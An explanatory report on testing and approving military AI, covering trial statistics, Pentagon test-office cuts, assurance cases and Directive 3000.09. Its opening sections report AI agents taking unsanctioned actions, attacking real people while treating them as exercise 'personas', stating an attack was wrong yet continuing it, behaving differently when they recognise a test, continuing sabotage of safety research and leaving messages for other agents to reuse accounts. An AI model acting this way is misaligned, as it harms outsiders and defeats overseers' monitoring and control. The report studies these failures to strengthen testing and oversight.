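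Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. At that rate, a single run would have had roughly a four-in-five chance of showing nothing wrong, and three runs would have missed the problem about half the time. Some of the variation came from a faulty prompt, which in some runs led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But UK AISI found the same conduct in some runs where the instructions were sound.

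During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the attack. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, a summary replaces it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then either let the model resume, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

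With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. A further section telling it not to attack cut this to 3 runs in 25. The explicit ban therefore worked far better than the added evidence, though with so few runs, the true failure rate with the ban could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models in the replays showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. The exception, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

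The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to the danger. Mythos 5 often concluded from weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it relied on a project file meant for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use those assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured carrying on. The researchers point out that a monitor reading such reasoning may find the action justified and raise no alarm. Asking a model what it would do and reading its explanation afterwards are easy checks, but these findings make them less reliable for a military agency.

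More testing helps only up to a point, because long runs take time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Anthropic's experience with another model, whose most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored internal use. Restricting what a system can do is more dependable. UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and wants containment that works whatever the model does. The military equivalent would be to give an agent only the connections its task needs and have a person approve any irreversible step.

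### Interaction between systems

Systems that behave well alone can behave badly when they interact, because the output of one becomes the input of the other. For example, two neighbouring countries could each use a border-warning program that raises its own side's alert level when the other side's forces raise theirs. A single false alarm could then raise both sides to their highest alert level, even though both programs are working as designed.

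Payne's simulated accidents were partly of this kind. They occurred in 86% of the games, and only the player whose action had changed was told that it was unintended. The opponent saw an escalation and had to infer whether it was intended. Game length also differed between pairings of models. Claude Sonnet 4 against a copy of itself finished in 7 turns, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40. Each of these pairings played only one game, so the difference could be chance.

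Agents in the July test interacted in an unplanned way. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing accounts the agent had set up, and later agents found and used them. This also makes the failure rate harder to estimate, because the usual methods assume that one trial does not influence the next, and here some did.

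A state can test its own systems together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten systems form 45 pairs, as well as larger groups. The state can't test its systems against an opponent's software because it doesn't have that software, so how they would interact remains unknown. The sensible precaution is to limit what any system may do in response to another machine before a person has reviewed the situation.

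### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements rely on a system behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. An image classifier can't do otherwise, but a frontier model may notice signs of a test, such as an oddly tidy scenario or a server that responds implausibly, and act differently. More trials can't remove this uncertainty, because each one is also a test and the model may still behave differently in real operations.

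Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges to find out how common the July conduct was. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the runs where it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
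| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to recognise that the exercise was a test of their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not determine how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test. GPT-5.5's clean score is also less reassuring than it looks, since a model that held back because of obstacles might attack if the obstacles were smaller.

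Recognising a test can also make the measured rate of bad conduct too high. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was receiving were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely than it would on a real network, so its 32% figure could be too high. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model has noted that its surroundings are simulated.

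That advice makes sense because models also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Armed forces often rehearse on the same software they would use in war, so an agent that mistook a real operation for an exercise would be a serious hazard.

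Even a model that doesn't recognise a test may behave well only in the situation the testers chose. In a separate evaluation, UK AISI found no case of a model sabotaging safety research unprompted. But when the institute tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, a difference that didn't appear in the first test.

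Evaluators can measure part of this uncertainty by recording how often a model identifies a test and comparing its behaviour when it does with its behaviour when it doesn't, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) warns that failing to find deception in a model does not prove its absence. It therefore recommends also testing whether the surrounding controls would contain a model that misbehaved undetected, and starting trials in realistic settings with unclassified information, few permissions and low stakes. An agency that followed this advice would widen a model's permissions as evidence accumulated, but would still treat its behaviour in situations unlike those already tested as unknown.

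## Testing a system before it is fielded

An agency that wants to widen a system's permissions as evidence accumulates must produce that evidence, mostly through test and evaluation. Official texts often call this TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Before a system is fielded, or put into operational use, testers check that it meets its specification, suits its mission and works under realistic conditions.

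The Pentagon divides testing into three kinds, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and government engineers do developmental testing while they can still change the design. Government testers then do operational testing, to see how well the system works in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, to see whether it survives attack and does the intended damage.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has the most detailed public rules for AI on the second and third kinds. The manual leaves out generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature, so it suits the hypothetical vehicle-marking program much better than it suits a frontier model.

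### The mission and the measures of failure

Testers begin by writing down the mission and the operating conditions, meaning the places, inputs, opponents and tasks the system has to handle. "Find military vehicles in drone video" is too vague to test. For the hypothetical program, a usable statement would specify the terrain, lighting, altitude, camera, vehicle types, the enemy's likely camouflage and how many seconds an operator has for each box. Under the manual, planners must also consider what could push a system outside its expected limits, such as corrupted data, and choose test cases accordingly.

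Next, testers decide what counts as a failure. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because if only 1 vehicle in 100 is military, a program that marks nothing is 99% accurate. Testers instead use recall, the share of real targets that the program finds, and precision, the share of its marks that are right. Precision depends on how common targets are, so testers have to calculate it for the traffic the unit expects to meet. Some errors also need their own limits, since an army might tolerate a few tractors being marked as gun carriers but almost no ambulances.

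It helps to set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, because a team under deadline pressure can otherwise choose a threshold the system already meets. Under the manual, each programme sets its own pass marks.

### Data the developers have not seen

The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers fit the model to the training set and tune it on the validation set. Developers and testers share a third set, which they use to assess the finished model. Testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, from the developers, and it must not share any examples with the other three.

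The fourth, independent set is needed because developers who can see their scores on shared data can keep adjusting the program until it passes. The program may then work well on those images but on little else. The independent set has to include familiar conditions, new ones and some faulty inputs, and it should grow over time.

Keeping the training and test sets apart takes some care. Suppose the program's developers cut the video from one drone flight into 10,000 frames and divided them at random between the two sets. The same tank in the same field would appear in both, and a high score would mostly measure memorization. Testers should hold back whole flights for testing, and preferably whole regions.

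Testers also need to test the version that soldiers will use. Engineers often compress a model to fit the small computer on a drone, and compression can change the model's output. The manual tells testers to take this into account.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, testers look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

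(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The solution is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than this, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Rearranging gives the number of trials they need:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives just over 298, so testers need 299 clean trials to show that the rate is lower. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives the approximate upper bound on the failure rate. Lowering the bound tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many trials, and a bound of one in a million would take about three million.

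When some trials fail, testers set the upper bound at the value of *p* for which that many failures or fewer would occur 5% of the time. Three failures in 300 trials is an observed rate of 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.6%. The hypothetical army wants its program to find 90 of every 100 vehicles, so the program can miss at most 10%. If it finds 95 of 100 in testing, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10.2%, slightly too high to demonstrate that it meets the requirement. If it finds 950 of 1,000, the bound falls to about 6.3%.

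Demanding a perfect run has a cost too. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow some failures if they run more trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

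The formula is easy to misuse. Three hundred frames of one parked tank are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever confuses the program in the first frame will probably confuse it in the rest. Repeated submissions also weaken the evidence. If a contractor submits ten versions that each fail 1% of the time, and testers give each a fresh set of 299 trials, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version passes without a failure.

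The US armed services have no common rules for testing AI systems. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), by Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, each service's test authority sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and attack scenarios. If the Air Force had certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence.

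### When the bound no longer applies

The calculation assumes that future uses come from the same pool of cases as the tests and that the system hasn't changed. A new version of the model breaks the second assumption because it has its own unknown failure rate. The old trials may still be a reason for optimism, but they no longer support the calculated figure, so the agency has to test again.

The bound also no longer applies if the setting changes, and an average can hide the problem. Suppose testers of the hypothetical program ran 280 trials by day and 19 by night, all without a failure. Together, these trials give a 1% upper bound on the failure rate, but only for a unit that flies by day and night in those proportions. For a unit that flies only at night, the relevant evidence is the 19 night trials, which give a bound of nearly 15%. Four kinds of terrain, three of lighting and two altitudes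 make 24 combinations, and a separate 1% bound for each would take 7,176 trials without a failure.

An opponent can make the bound less reliable than either of these does, because an opponent can choose the conditions the program faces instead of leaving them to chance. Suppose one paint scheme in a thousand makes the hypothetical program overlook a vehicle. In random trials the program would miss about 0.1% of vehicles. If an opponent discovered the scheme and used it on every vehicle, the program would miss nearly all of them. More random trials would not help, so testers have to search for such weaknesses deliberately.

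### Simulation and red teams

Simulation helps testers cover the large number of combinations, and events too rare or dangerous to stage. The Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges. Its officials told GAO that they can run far more repetitions in simulation than on a physical range, including in weather the range doesn't have that day. The manual also encourages tests that combine real equipment with simulated forces.

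Ten thousand simulated trials without a failure put a tight bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulated snow lacks the glare of real snow, the result may be a poor guide to how the system will perform in a winter campaign. The manual therefore requires testers to check how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its surroundings. One way is to run a few hundred cases both in the simulator and outdoors, then compare the failures as well as the averages.

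A red team is a group that plays the attacker. Under the manual, live-fire testing of AI has to include several kinds of attack:

- *poisoning*, which corrupts the data that developers use for training or testing
- *evasion*, which presents inputs designed to deceive the finished model
- *interrogation* and *extraction*, which query a model or otherwise draw information out of it

A red team might try to fool the hypothetical program with nets, decoys, odd paint and hay bales on a tank's roof. If the team could also query the program thousands of times, it could use a computer to search for the most effective disguise.

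A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one proves much less because the result depends on the team's skill, time and access. A useful report states all three. Courtney worries that a system could cope with unfamiliar inputs in operational tests and still be open to deliberate attack. He wants a red-team exercise to be a compulsory stage in testing every AI model. The manual's list of attacks partly meets this demand, but it comes under live-fire testing, which a decision aid on a headquarters computer may never undergo.

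### Operators and field trials

Tests of the software alone cannot show how many errors it and its operator will make together. Suppose the hypothetical program misses 5% of military vehicles and an unaided operator misses 10%. If their misses are independent and the operator searches the whole picture, the pair will miss 0.5%. If the operator looks only inside the boxes the program draws, the pair will miss at least 5%, and more if the operator dismisses some correct boxes. Testers have to find out which of these happens, preferably with ordinary operators working normal shifts.

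Under the manual, testers check whether users can predict what a system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time. The results can surprise developers and reveal problems that better software alone would not fix. In the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, expert test pilots could override an AI that flew in simulated dogfights or real aircraft. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*.

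The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, recommends testing trust and teamwork early to avoid costly rework. A companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems with little or no operator involvement. Fewer people can catch an error in these systems, so the software and any means of stopping it need stricter tests. GAO notes that such guidebooks, unlike formal policy, are generally optional.

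Field trials come last. Soldiers fly the actual drone in whatever weather there is, while other soldiers hide vehicles and jam the radio link. Such trials are too expensive to run by the thousand, so they mainly serve to check the predictions from earlier stages. If the laboratory tests predicted a detection rate of 95% but the hypothetical program finds only 45 of 60 vehicles in the field, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The earlier tests left something out, and testers should find out what it was before an official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

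### General-purpose models

The first step of this sequence is difficult to apply to a frontier model, because the model has no fixed task. A failure rate means little until someone has defined what counts as a trial, and an agency has to do that separately for each use, such as summarising intercepted messages in one language for one kind of analyst.

Buyers therefore often compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, but they become less useful once the best models solve nearly all the tasks, when the benchmark is said to be saturated. On a test of 200 questions, scores of 98% and 99% differ by two answers, which could easily be chance, and neither score indicates how the models would do on harder work.

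The other common problem is contamination, which occurs when published questions and answers end up in the training data of later models. A model may then reproduce an answer without being able to solve similar problems. Testers can look for this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the old ones were in the training data.

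Unpublished data is the usual remedy. NIST took this approach in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The data has to stay private, but a supplier could keep any secret questions that testers send to its server. An agency therefore needs either a contract that forbids this or a copy of the model on its own computers.

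Even a fresh and difficult benchmark tests only the model. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, a military campaign. The results also depend on the data the platform supplies, the instructions it adds, the tools it lets the model operate, and what officers do with the answers. For example, a model that reasons correctly from last week's map can still recommend the wrong building. Testers need to run whole tasks through the complete system, with staff officers using it, and trace each bad outcome to its cause.

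The manual already requires this kind of whole-system evaluation for the AI it covers. An agency could apply the same method to a language model without waiting for the revision, though it would have to develop its own measures of failure.

Some testing of frontier models takes place before they reach the armed forces. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part. Central testing can spare each agency from repeating general checks, such as whether a model helps with cyber attacks, but it can't replace testing the model for the agency's own use.

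### The Pentagon's operational test office

Testing also needs people who don't answer to the programme they are judging. In the Pentagon, the main office for this is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter that Senator Warren and other lawmakers sent to Defense Secretary Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The armed services run the tests, while the office approves operational test plans for major programmes and judges whether the testing was adequate. Its director reports to both the secretary and Congress.

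In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. He argued in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that redundant and non-essential functions were hampering the rapid deployment of weapons. The order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

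The office has since regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a second report under the same title, lists authorised civilian positions by area. These totalled 89 in May 2025, 30 that June and 45 in January 2026. The lawmakers' letter gives a different starting figure, 126. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to 4, and then to 5.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Counting all civilian posts, there were about three programmes per post before the cut, nearly six just after it and almost four in January 2026. This ratio is a rough measure of workload because some posts are administrative, and it doesn't capture lost expertise. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also saw a higher risk that weapons would reach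 troops with undocumented shortcomings. Staff have an interest in a larger office, but GAO agreed that the office's capacity had fallen.

A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure rooms it needs for classified programmes.

Coverage is thinnest on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Defense News, 2026) reported that the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to watch more of them. Staff fear that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. AI programs that have to deliver quickly are natural candidates for the fast track.

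The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The 2026 defence act, however, requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next act that would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI perform as expected against adaptive opponents. If the cut and the new duties both took effect, the office would take on some of its hardest testing problems with a third of its budget.

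The public can also see less of the results. According to the letter, the office's website no longer carried any of its unclassified annual reports by the end of July 2026.

### Shared tools and standards

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are trying to buy some of the testing capacity they lack. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that gives tasks to an AI system, records its output and scores it. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026), the project is called MYSTIC DEPOT, and the harness must work with any supplier's system, including on computers cut off from outside networks. The agencies also want new benchmarks that are hard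 to game, automated red-team attacks and simulated network failures.

The most useful requirement may be to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Under the announcement, which Military Times quoted in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the test is whether the team achieves better mission outcomes than either would separately. A tool could raise benchmark scores and still fail that test.

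Congress has also ordered a common standard. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act requires a Pentagon team to write an assessment framework covering performance standards, test procedures, documentation, security and ethics. The level of assessment must depend on the risk of each use. But Congress set no performance thresholds, as Basumallik and colleagues observe, and the duty to assess existing systems covers only those with at least 500 users a year. They point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. A targeting tool used by a staff of forty could be exempt even though a popular office chatbot would have to be assessed.

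NSPM-11 also required officials to draw up a roadmap for computing resources that should include an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money. A test range would let agencies try systems against realistic networks, sensors and opponents. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard test methods for review by the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

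Delivery is hard to confirm from outside:

| Item | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation harness | Proposals due 24 March 2026 | No public award apparent |
| Team to write the assessment framework | 1 June 2026 | Date passed; the act requires a briefing to Congress, not a public notice |
| Roadmap including a test range | 3 September 2026 | Date passed; no duty to publish |
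| Standard test methods | 3 October 2026 | Date passed; publication only "where appropriate" |
| Assessment framework | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessment of major AI systems | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

An agency may have met a deadline with a classified document, so the lack of a public one doesn't prove that it missed the deadline. The later deadlines are a problem even if everyone meets them, because the Pentagon has a 30-day target for new models and could go through many generations of them before the first compulsory assessments are complete.

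### Does testing delay fielding?

Hegseth argues for cutting the test office because duplicate reviews use up time that soldiers don't have. A separate memorandum in November 2025 directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. Programme managers often cite problems found in testing as a reason for delay. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials critical of the cut accepted that a smaller office could speed up fielding, but warned of the risk of losing independent oversight.

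GAO's December 2025 report gives a different explanation of the delays. Programmes often start with over-optimistic plans, and tests reveal problems that were already there. Major programmes are now expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 in 2019. Late testing adds to the delay because flaws are expensive to fix once the design is settled. Air Force test officials told GAO that test teams traditionally shared their findings only after the final report was signed, so developers could keep building on a fault that testers had already found.

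GAO proposes testing earlier and more often. It wants testers to help plan a programme from the start, test successive versions in short cycles, use digital copies of the product, and collect users' opinions throughout. It made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon accepted seven fully and five in part. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for building regular user feedback into test plans, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. In August 2026 the lawmakers wrote that the department had not yet addressed any of the recommendations.

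For AI, some of the delay comes from getting permission to run software on a military network, which has little to do with performance tests. Courtney reports that this permission routinely takes three to six months or longer, against the 30-day target for new models. In the Army, approval for an office network doesn't extend to computers in the field, which need a separate assessment. Cutting the operational test office would not shorten either process.

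He proposes matching the checks to the risk. Office chatbots would go through automated certification in 72 hours. Logistics and analysis tools that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review by the next service. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would still go through the full process, under a joint authority. Nobody has shown that a 15-day review would catch the important faults.

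Automation will also help some systems much more than others. With a shared harness and a protected test set, an agency could run 2,995 image trials on each new version of the hypothetical program in an afternoon. The same number of drone flights, at ten a day, would take about 300 days. Continuous testing can therefore remove much of the delay for software that sorts images or documents. For a weapon, it can catch faults before the expensive trials begin, but the trials will still take time.

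Neither side has measured how many months are at stake. According to the letter, the Pentagon had by May 2026 given Congress no analysis to justify its cuts, and GAO's recommended practices come from companies whose customers rarely try to defeat the product. GAO's account is still better supported, because it draws on decades of programme audits and explains why delays persist. Removing a late test may bring fielding forward, but it leaves operators to find the faults that the test would have caught.

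## Deciding whether a system may be fielded

Before soldiers may use a system, someone has to judge whether its test results are good enough for the intended use, state what could still go wrong, and take responsibility for the decision. An error rate that is tolerable in a program that warns a patrol may be too high for one that aims a missile.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, proposed organising the Pentagon's approval of AI around such cases. The top-level claim is always that a system used within its stated limits will do its job and create no unacceptable risks, from development to retirement. Developers divide this into smaller claims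 that testers can check.

The work has three phases. In the preparation phase, developers document the system, its scope and its foreseeable misuse. They also write the claims and agree on what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will judge it. They then test, fix and retest the system until the reviewers accept the case. After fielding, the unit monitors the system and reassesses it at intervals and after major changes, because the acceptance holds only while the system stays within its scope and its risks remain acceptable.

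Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument because an unsafe system can pass every separate review. In their example, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether someone could make the robot move dangerously by tampering with its sensor input. In an assurance case, a reviewer could see that no evidence supports the claim that the robot resists such tampering. Kapusta and colleagues also expect faster approvals, since developers could reuse one body of evidence instead of repeating tests for each office.

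They report no trial of the framework, so the gain in speed is a prediction. It also contains no risk thresholds and doesn't specify who should do what. A developer could still write an impressive case by choosing only claims the system can meet, so the most useful question for a reviewer to ask may be which claim is missing.

### A case for the vehicle-marking program

A short case for the hypothetical vehicle-marking program might cover reconnaissance over desert in daylight, with invented results:

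| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The program finds at least 90 of every 100 military vehicles | It found 950 of 1,000 on withheld flights; the upper bound on its miss rate is 6.3% | No trials in dust storms |
| Operators catch most false marks | On normal shifts they dismissed 460 of 500 | No trial lasted longer than a week |
| A false mark cannot lead to a strike by itself | Orders require confirmation by a second sensor | Nobody has measured how often both sensors make the same mistake |
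| Simple disguises rarely work | Four red-team members with nets and paint hid 3 of 40 vehicles in two weeks | The team had no copy of the program on which to search for better disguises |
| The unit can notice and stop bad marks | The program logs every mark and has a tested off switch | Nobody has the job of reading the logs |

Some of these gaps are easy to close. The unit can assign someone to read the logs and stop using the program during dust storms. The gap about shared mistakes is more serious. In the earlier example, where 100 of 10,000 vehicles were military, the program wrongly marked 495 civilian ones. Operators who dismiss 92% of false marks let about 40 through. A second sensor with the same error rate would confirm about 2 of those 40 if its mistakes were independent of the program's. If the sensor repeated half of the program's mistakes, it would confirm about 20. The official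 can't tell from the case as written which figure is closer.

The safeguards also reject some correct detections. If the program finds 95 of the 100 military vehicles, the operators wrongly dismiss 5% of those correct marks and the second sensor fails to confirm 5% of the rest, only about 86 vehicles are confirmed, fewer than the 90 the army wanted. The army could use unconfirmed marks to warn troops, who lose little if they avoid what turns out to be a tractor, and require confirmation only for strikes.

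### Naming and accepting the residual risk

The official needs the residual risk stated in words that a person outside the test team can understand. For the hypothetical program, the statement might read: "In desert daylight, the system may fail to mark up to 6 in 100 military vehicles. Of every 10,000 vehicles, 2 to 20 civilian vehicles may reach a commander as confirmed targets. Performance at night, in snow and in towns is unknown."

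An official could accept this risk for warning troops, refuse it for supporting strikes until testers have measured the shared mistakes, and limit the approval to the tested version. Restrictions work better when the software enforces them, for example by switching off the marks at dusk, than when a tired operator has to remember them. The official also has to be free to refuse, so a programme manager whose career depends on a delivery date is a poor choice to sign alone.

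The Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* offers a way to score the risks that bear on this decision. The guide is voluntary, and its questions are explicitly not go/no-go criteria. Assessors sort risks into six groups: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. They rate each risk on a four-level scale for probability and another for consequence, then use a matrix to combine the ratings into a score. They then choose safeguards and score the risk again. In the guide's example, a safeguard that changes a risk with extreme consequences from "likely" to "very unlikely" lowers its score from 12 to 4.

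Decision-makers set their own thresholds. The guide gives an example in which every risk must score below 6, every group must total below 30, and the risk of harm to people and the environment must be zero. If a system misses the chosen thresholds, someone more senior should make the decision.

The scoring is too coarse for targeting. The lowest probability band runs from 0 to about 20%, so a one-in-six chance of an extreme outcome gets the same 4 points as a one-in-a-million chance, and both score below 6. The zero-harm condition doesn't fix this, because no targeting aid could meet it. The score also depends on the period assessed. A 1% chance per mission is "very unlikely", but over 100 missions the chance of at least one occurrence is about 63%, which is "likely" and triples the score. Group totals depend on whether assessors list a problem as one risk or two.

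The guide is more useful for systems that depend on each other. Assessors estimate how strongly one system influences another, as a percentage, and add that share of the first system's residual risk to the second's. If the influence is 30%, a social score of 7 in the first system adds 2.1 to the second system's score. The percentage will usually be a guess, but estimating it makes assessors of a targeting aid consider the mapping software it relies on.

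### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon adds a special approval process for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version) governs the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including non-lethal ones. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, and autonomous systems that are not weapons.

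The main distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is whether an operator selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise targets, time the shot and home in, but it may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous because they don't wait for permission to attack, although the operator can stop them.

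A particular formation of tanks, for example, is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who sends a drone against one column of tanks is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while an operator who tells it to attack any tank of a certain model is letting the drone select the targets.

The hypothetical program's status under the directive depends on how it is used. If it is not connected to a weapon, the directive does not cover it. If it is built into an armed drone to point out targets to a gunner, it becomes part of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the drone fires at whatever the program marks, the whole system is an autonomous weapon.

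### The senior review

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding.

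| What the officials verify | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits | The weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or seek new input | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
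| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Testers have assessed performance in those conditions |
| Correction | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Monitoring is in place, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

It makes sense to review a system twice, at the design stage and again after it is built, because some faults are easy to fix only in the design. An engineer can add an abort function to a missile's design in a day, but adding one to a finished missile may mean redesigning its radio.

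The directive sets no maximum error rate. It aims to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it makes clear that this doesn't mean avoiding risk by never attacking. The three officials therefore have to decide what level is acceptable for each weapon, which is a good reason to give them a statement of the residual risk as well as a test report.

"Fielding" covers any operational use, including the use of prototypes, so a system bought through a fast-track purchase still needs review. Experiments and early laboratory work are exempt. The directive requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it, but doesn't define "substantially".

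Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting equipment
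- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming

These weapons must still undergo testing and legal review, and the directive's rules on human judgment still apply. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the word "defending" leaves a lot of room, because a drone in enemy territory could treat almost any attack as self-defence. Limiting targets to equipment also protects people less than it seems to, since an attack on a tank can kill its crew.

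The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit for a waiver and doesn't require anyone to publish it, whereas waivers under the 2024 framework lasted up to a year and agencies had to report them. But the waiver covers only the senior review and its checklist. The services must still conduct their separate legal reviews, and systems must still be designed for human judgment.

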